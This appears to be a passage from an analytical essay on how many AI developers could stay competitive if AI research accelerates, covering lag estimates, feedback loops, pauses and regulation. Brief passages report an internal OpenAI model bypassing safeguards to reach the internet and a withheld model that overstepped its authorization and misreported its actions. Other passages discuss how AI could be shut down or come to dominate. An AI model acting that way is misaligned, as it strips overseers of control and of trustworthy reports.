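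People who delegate a choice to an AI agent can still control that choice by setting the agent's budget, listing the suppliers it may use and replacing it if it chooses badly. Even if AI agents made nearly every purchase, companies would still own the hardware and receive the income, so selection would continue to favour models that satisfied those companies. Some of the agents' biases are also fairly easy to reduce. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, giving agents missing information and asking them to reconsider their assumptions weakened their favouritism. But Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a product's position on the page had little effect.

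Hendrycks also thinks institutions could oppose selection, and his proposals include regulation and groups of AI systems that restrain selfish ones. He worries that people will keep their formal authority but stop using it. A manager who has approved an agent's last thousand purchases may approve the next without reading it, and a company that checks everything may lose business to one that doesn't.

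Large AI systems are easier to control than small ones because they need data centres, which have identifiable owners, locations and power bills. A court or regulator can order the owner to shut a system down. Small open-weight models can run on ordinary computers, where copying is much harder to police, but they would have less computing power to earn money or outcompete larger systems. As long as the most capable lineages need large data centres, the owners can decide which ones keep running, provided they continue to monitor what runs there.

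## Would coexistence survive a sharp acceleration of AI research?

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four to eight months, which matters little to most customers at the current pace of research. If research became five times faster and followers still took four to eight months to catch up, the leader could be further ahead of them than GPT-5 was of GPT-4. If followers sped up as much as the leader, the gap in capability wouldn't grow. Whether several lineages would stay strong enough to check one another therefore depends largely on why followers trail.

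### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier leaders on its capabilities index, and found that the open model was four months behind on average. This estimate is lenient because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader once that leader is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the earlier leader, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

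Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on hacking and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

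| Source | Followers | Measure | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, Jan–May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | Several benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
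| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, Oct 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers seemed to be gaining. But it warned that open models might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Based on Epoch AI's October figure, open models may have been slower to match it, though the two organisations used different tests.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are, because their developers may tune them more heavily for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private figure could be too high, because people often run private benchmarks through outside hosting companies, which may serve slightly worse versions of open models.

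Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that only ten weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be behind in hacking, so this doesn't refute Amodei's estimate. Epoch AI's October figure is within his range.

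The top closed developers are closer together. In Epoch AI's May scores, the best Google and Anthropic models were each about three points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or two to three months of progress at 15 points a year. In the recalculated June scores, Anthropic had caught up and Google was about five months behind. Human voters saw even less difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena ratings from March of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,481 for OpenAI, which means Anthropic would win about 53% of direct votes between the two.

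### The same lag at a faster pace

The gap in index points is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the lag. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag makes a gap of 5 points. If progress ran five times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 25 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If followers also caught up five times faster, the lag would fall to about 24 days and the gap would stay at 5 points.

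The four-month lag gives 5 points, less than the 8 that Epoch AI measured, because that lag comes from the lenient test. A six-month lag gives 7.5 points, which is closer, so the table uses six months. The last column shows what a follower would score on a benchmark where the leader scores 90%, using the S-shaped curve described earlier with a steepness of 0.2.

| Leader's speed | Followers' catching up | Lag | Gap | Follower's result |
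|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 6 months | 7.5 points | 67% |
| Five times faster | Five times faster | 1.2 months | 7.5 points | 67% |
| Five times faster | Twice as fast | 3 months | 19 points | 17% |
| Five times faster | No faster | 6 months | 37.5 points | Under 1% |

A follower that gets 67% could still check much of the leader's work, but one that gets under 1% could check almost no work of that difficulty. The steepness is only illustrative, and nobody knows whether the index would behave the same way this far above today's scores.

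The usual way of reporting the lag would not show this change. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). The two are equal when progress is steady.

Suppose the leader and a follower six months behind are both improving by 15 points a year, and then the leader speeds up fivefold. Half a year later, the follower reaches the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking gap is still six months. A report that open models were "still six months behind" would be accurate but very misleading, because the leader is now 37.5 points ahead, and the follower would need two and a half years at 15 points a year to reach the leader's current level.

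### What sets the lag?

Many followers have much less computing power than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The article considers three ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models.

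The paper argues that poorer developers probably can't invent faster, because testing an idea takes computing power, and AI developers spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Distillation helps more. It might let a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, though probably not ten times as much.

Reproducing a known result can be quick. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. A number of developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power.

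But a follower still has to train its own model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. Suppose a follower is six months behind because it needs three months to work out what the leader did and three months to train. If AI made the working out five times faster but left the training time unchanged, the lag would fall to 3.6 months. At 75 points a year, the gap would be 22.5 points, three times what it is now.

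The leader has to train its models too, so the same delay limits how fast it can accelerate. It can avoid part of the delay by improving models after the main training run, which takes much less time. A follower could do the same if it knew what to change.

Automation might also reduce how much followers learn about the leader's methods. Ideas now spread when researchers publish, talk to friends or change employers. If AI systems did most of a company's research, fewer people would know its methods and be able to take them elsewhere. But one stolen copy of the weights could give a rival most of what the leader had. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make such theft harder.

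A shortage of chips is a good reason to expect a slower acceleration, because the leader's automated researchers need computing power both to operate and to run experiments. People often cite the shortage as a reason to expect continued rivalry too, but it doesn't help followers that have even fewer chips. If computing power determines how far followers lag behind the leader, an acceleration would probably leave most developers behind a few rich ones before any of those few pulled away from the others.

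Epoch AI notes that a company with more chips can also run more copies of its best model to work on its own research. Its lead in capability could then grow even if its lead in computing power stayed the same.

### Could a few months become a permanent lead?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Whether one project gets such a lead depends partly on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with how far behind the nearest rival is. If the rival is months behind, several projects go through a transition that takes years together, but the leader may finish one that takes days before the rival starts.

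Given the lags above, a transition lasting several years would leave room for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and probably some Chinese developers. A month-long transition might leave room for only one developer, or two if they happened to be level at the time. If the transition took somewhere between a month and several years, the result could depend on which developer finished its large training run first.

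A lead doesn't always lead to dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to prevent all future rivals from emerging. Bostrom accepted that human organisations hold back for reasons such as fear of failure and internal disagreement, but thought an AI system might have fewer such reasons. His argument is stronger for an AI acting on its own goals than for a company that has a board and employees and operates under a government that can send in the police.

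*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI speeds up its own research until it makes about a year's progress in a week. A Chinese rival still stays in the race, partly because China steals the American company's model weights. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese systems end the rivalry by agreeing to build a common successor, an outcome that counting the competitors beforehand would not have predicted.

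Robin Hanson argued that a single winner was unlikely in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one small project could build an AI that improved its own design and very quickly became unstoppable. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small improvements in many places, and that a project that trades with others should outgrow one that works alone. He also pointed out that farming and industry had each made the whole economy grow much faster without one group taking over.

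The record since 2023 fits Hanson's account better so far. Progress has come from large organisations spending heavily on many improvements, and rivals have reproduced the important ones within months. But his argument depends on leaders continuing to trade. A developer that could do more with its best model by keeping it for research would have less reason to sell access, and rivals would learn less from the model. Early industrialisation also gave Britain great power over much of the world for decades, which makes the historical comparison less reassuring.

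### How strong are the feedback loops?

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could speed up its own development, by writing better software, designing better chips, or running chip factories. They expect AI to automate these tasks in that order, with each new feedback loop adding to the earlier ones.

| Loops in operation | Longest delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who gains power |
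|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a model | 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the US |
| Software and chip design | Many months, to make enough new chips | 75% | Also the chip industry in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| All three | Years, to build factories | 90% | A wider industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

These are the researchers' own rough probabilities, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They apply once AI has fully automated the work in question.

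A loop accelerates if r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles, is above 1. Each doubling of output then raises research effort enough to make the next doubling faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

A simple model shows how much depends on r. Suppose software quality A grows as cumulative research R raised to the power r, and the AI systems' research effort is proportional to A:

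A ∝ Rʳ, dR/dt ∝ A

Each doubling of A then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, ten doublings take 19 months when r is 1.2, because each takes 11% less time than the last. They take 30 months when r is 1, and about six years when r is 0.8, because each then takes 19% longer. All three values of r are well within the range of the estimate, so we can't tell from present evidence whether an acceleration would be over before followers caught up.

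Even strong feedback loops eventually reach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues think that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹³ before reaching them. A leader that slowed near a limit would give followers time to catch up, unless it had used its lead to stop them.

The software loop is the most worrying for anyone who wants many lineages, because it can run without cooperation from chip makers or foreign factories. But an acceleration inside the United States could involve several American companies with similar algorithms and similar numbers of chips, so concentration in one country doesn't have to mean a single lineage.

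In 2026 AI was helping to develop AI, but there was little sign of a runaway feedback loop. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also judged that year that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). A fivefold speed-up would require AI to do 80% of the work instantly. This simple calculation assumes that the remaining work is no easier to speed up than before, and that AI does the same research people would have done. A model with much better ideas could speed up progress by more.

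Automation is already further along in some kinds of research. Claude Mythos 5 designed improved quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This works well when a computer can score each attempt quickly and with little computing power. Testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and many chips, so AI research as a whole should be harder to automate this way.

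In a safety assessment quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The designation triggers stronger safeguards. It is a judgement about what the model can do, so it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

### Models that customers can't buy

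Market data are becoming less useful for judging who leads, because developers no longer sell everything they have. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities. Most customers could use the model for office work or programming, but their usage couldn't reflect its hacking ability. On 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major encryption standards.

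OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. So an unreleased model isn't always evidence of a secret lead. This one had a defect that would have mattered to customers, and OpenAI released its replacement less than two months after announcing that it would hold the model back.

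Unreleased models matter more as research accelerates. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of the one it sells, a comparison of released models leaves out about 4 index points of progress at the current pace and would leave out 19 at five times that pace. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models.

A developer's market share could even fall while its lead grew. Serving customers and running automated research both take chips, so a developer with a much better research model might move chips from serving customers to research. Its traffic on OpenRouter would shrink, and an observer with only the share data might conclude that it was falling behind.

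Followers could also keep plenty of customers after falling too far behind to limit the leader's power, since many customers already prefer a cheaper model for routine work. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The market could therefore still support several lineages when only one mattered to the balance of power, so their commercial success could be misleading.

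### Pauses and governments

Developers and governments could also change the number of lineages deliberately. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the four largest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards to get internet access. The company resumed after cutting its models off from the internet, and said the pause had set it back competitively.

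Anthropic announced a more limited delay on 30 November. It would start the main training run for its next model in January instead of November, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, and that Amodei would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

A developer that pauses alone loses little ground now but would lose much more during an acceleration. At the current pace of 15 points a year, a six-week pause sets it back by at most 1.7 index points. At 75 points a year, the same pause would set it back by 8.6 points, more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A developer in a close race would then find it much harder to stop for six weeks, even though its reasons for stopping would probably be stronger. The 14-day wait would set it back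 less, by about 0.6 points now and 3 at the faster pace.

If the leaders all slowed together, followers would have time to catch up. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, under which developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each successive threshold. If the leaders stopped at one of these thresholds, a follower six months behind that continued at its normal pace would catch up six months later, and several lineages would then be level. But if the follower didn't stop there too, it would take the lead, so the limit would preserve the rivalry only if it bound everyone able to reach it.

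Voluntary agreement may not last long enough for that. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments and outside audits, and to let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. Such a law would stop careful American companies from losing out to careless ones. Chinese developers outside the United States wouldn't be bound by the law, although they might accept similar limits by treaty.

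Such a law could also reduce the number of competitors. Audits and resident inspectors would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of OpenAI's. A regulator would have particular reason to ban dangerous open-weight releases, because nobody can recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A ban might be worth it for safety, but it would leave the most capable part of the market to closed lineages.

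Chip export restrictions already affect the rivalry between countries. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese companies have trouble getting advanced chips. It is less sure about the longer run, since China could make better chips of its own, and Chinese companies can meanwhile rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips in.

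A government that thought it was losing an international race might decide that domestic competition was wasteful. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American government takes most of the computing power from the leading company's domestic rivals and gives it to the leader. This could happen even to rivals that still had good models and satisfied customers.
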